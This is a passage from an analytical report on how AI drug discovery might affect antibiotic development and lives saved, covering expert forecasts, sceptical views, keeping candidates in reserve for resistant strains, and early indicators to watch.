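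But a share of sales is a poor measure of health. It could reach 25% because of a few profitable drugs for obesity or cancer, even with no new antibiotics. It could also rise while the total number of new drugs stayed the same, if AI became the usual way to find them. Several forecasters in the survey similarly said that one blockbuster could dominate the figures, while treatments for rare diseases would barely register. An antibiotic with $16 million in yearly sales would also barely register, however many lives it saved.

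A later survey, in June and July 2026, asked directly about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly.

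That is a difference of more than a million lives a year, but many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term. They blamed current deaths on poverty and weak health systems, and several thought AI might help mainly by reducing poverty. Their view makes sense for the three diseases they were asked about, which all have effective drugs already. New molecules should matter more for infections that resist every good drug.

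### Moderate and sceptical forecasts

Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* reports a moderate forecast that AI will cut the time to bring a drug to market by 20–25%, or about three years. Half of the saving would come from discovery. A 20–25% cut to the nine years in the worked example would save about two years and raise the number of lives saved within 15 years by roughly 70%.

Estimates for the trial stage alone are much smaller. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports a Tufts University analysis that found AI agents could speed up the clinical development of cancer drugs by about ten weeks and save up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials. Finishing ten weeks sooner would add about 6% to the lives saved in the example. The savings would help more if funders spent them on further trials.

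Sceptics doubt that AI will change the failure rate much. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) describes their concern that about 90% of new drugs could continue to fail because developers may begin trials without taking enough account of how people's bodies respond and differ. It also cites a survey suggesting that the number of development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, far less than the tripling in Case 1.

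The sceptics have some support from history, since earlier tools made parts of discovery far cheaper without making drugs cheaper to develop. OpenAI points out that the cost of developing an approved drug rose from about $5 million in the 1960s to $2.6 billion, even as combinatorial chemistry, which makes large numbers of molecules at once, improved 800-fold and DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold. AI could be different because it may also predict which molecules will fail, but researchers have yet to show that it can do this reliably for late trials.

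Szalay argues in an essay for the OECD that AI's largest benefit may be to make new drugs worth developing for smaller groups of patients. This could help people with rare cancers, for example. It would help less with antibiotics, because at plazomicin's price, even an antibiotic developed for free would need about 7,000 paying patients a year to cover its post-approval costs.

### Underestimated AI progress

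Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in 2026. Todd had forecast that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

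Todd's evidence doesn't show whether forecasts of health benefits are also too cautious. He scored forecasts of test results, company revenue and the use of AI at work, but none of health. A mathematics test gives results within hours, whereas a drug from a project that started in 2025 is very unlikely to have reached patients yet. Cautious forecasts about the whole economy have been right so far. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

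Forecasts of AI's abilities also have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were fairly close for most of the tests it covered. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

Some past forecasts about AI drugs have been too optimistic. According to BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* (2023), a fifth of an industry panel expected an AI drug to win approval in less than two years. More than three years later, none has. A further 42% expected an approval within five years, and they could still be right if regulators approve zasocitinib and people agree to call it an AI drug.

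Todd's finding is a good reason to expect more drug candidates and better predictions than most experts expect. In the worked example, an unexpected doubling of candidates saves only about 6% more lives if the number of trial places is fixed. An unexpected gain in the accuracy of predictions would matter more, and so would AI that sped up diagnosis or trials.

Asking AI for the forecast may not solve the problem yet. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. The most useful questions about antibiotics are conditional, such as how many more drugs would reach patients if Congress passed a subscription law or if trials cost half as much.

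### Candidates held in reserve

The three cases probably undervalue extra candidates, because a candidate can be useful without going on sale if developers keep it ready for a resistant strain that has not yet appeared. They could take it through phase 1, store the data and manufacturing instructions, and start larger trials only if doctors needed it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous new strain appears within 15 years, and that an effective drug would then save 5,000 lives a year. Having a candidate that has already passed phase 1 brings the drug to patients three years sooner, and there is a one-in-three chance that it works and wins approval. On average, the reserve candidate saves

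0.2 × ⅓ × 3 × 5,000 = 1,000 lives.

Most such candidates would never earn anything, so this benefit would not show up in sales or approvals. Three candidates that work in unrelated ways would have a 70% chance of at least one success and would save about 2,100 lives on average. Three near-copies would tend to fail together and might save few more lives than a single candidate.

This is a promising use for AI discovery because it needs a varied collection of molecules more than a few perfect ones, and it avoids the most expensive trials unless the strain appears. In the earlier economic example, phase 1 cost $10 million of the $114 million for all three phases. But patents would expire while the candidates were in storage, so a company would have little reason to keep them. A government or non-profit would have to own them or pay for their upkeep, and it would need a plan for running the later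 trials quickly.

The value of a reserve depends on how much warning doctors get. In Naghavi and colleagues' estimates, deaths attributable to carbapenem resistance in Gram-negative bacteria rose from 127,000 in 1990 to 216,000 in 2021. This increase was large but slow enough for developers to respond with new projects. Resistance to ceftriaxone in gonorrhoea, however, rose about sixfold in two years. Reserve candidates make most sense for bacteria that can become resistant this quickly and that few other drugs can treat.

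### Early signs to watch

It will take well over a decade to learn how many lives AI-found antibiotics save, but several earlier measurements could show whether the forecasts are on track.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Encouraging change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-found antibiotics in human trials | None known in December 2026 | Several enter phase 1 with money available for phase 2 |
| Antibacterials in human trials worldwide | 90 in 2025, including 15 innovative products | Both numbers rise |
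| New antibiotics on sale in rich countries | From 2 to 17 of 18 drugs, depending on the country, in 2020 | Launches follow approval within a year or two |
| Time to identify a highly resistant infection in US hospitals | 92 hours on average | Results arrive within hours |
| Patients in eight poorer countries who could receive a suitable drug | 6.9% in 2019 | The share rises several-fold |

If WHO's count of 232 preclinical products grows quickly while the number in trials stays near 90, the world will look like Case 1. If England's new contracts, European subscriptions or a US law make a difference, the first effect should be more trials of existing candidates, as happened with vaccines. Those trials could begin to appear within two or three years of a large and credible payment.

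Evidence on phase 1 success will arrive sooner than evidence on approval rates. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 90% phase 1 pass rate from a 62.5% one takes about 45 drugs in each group, while distinguishing a 27% chance of approval from a 16% one takes about 290. Even if AI-found antibiotics took all ten trial places each year, reaching 45 drugs would take more than four years and reaching 290 would take 29 years. Claims about phase 1 could therefore become fairly solid by the early 2030s, while claims about approval rates for antibiotics would still rest on very few drugs.

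The share of patients treated deserves the most attention because it has one of the largest effects on the forecast, and researchers can measure it before AI produces a drug by repeating Mishra and colleagues' estimate with newer sales data. If the share is still around 7% in 2030, even an excellent new antibiotic will probably not reach most of the people who need it.
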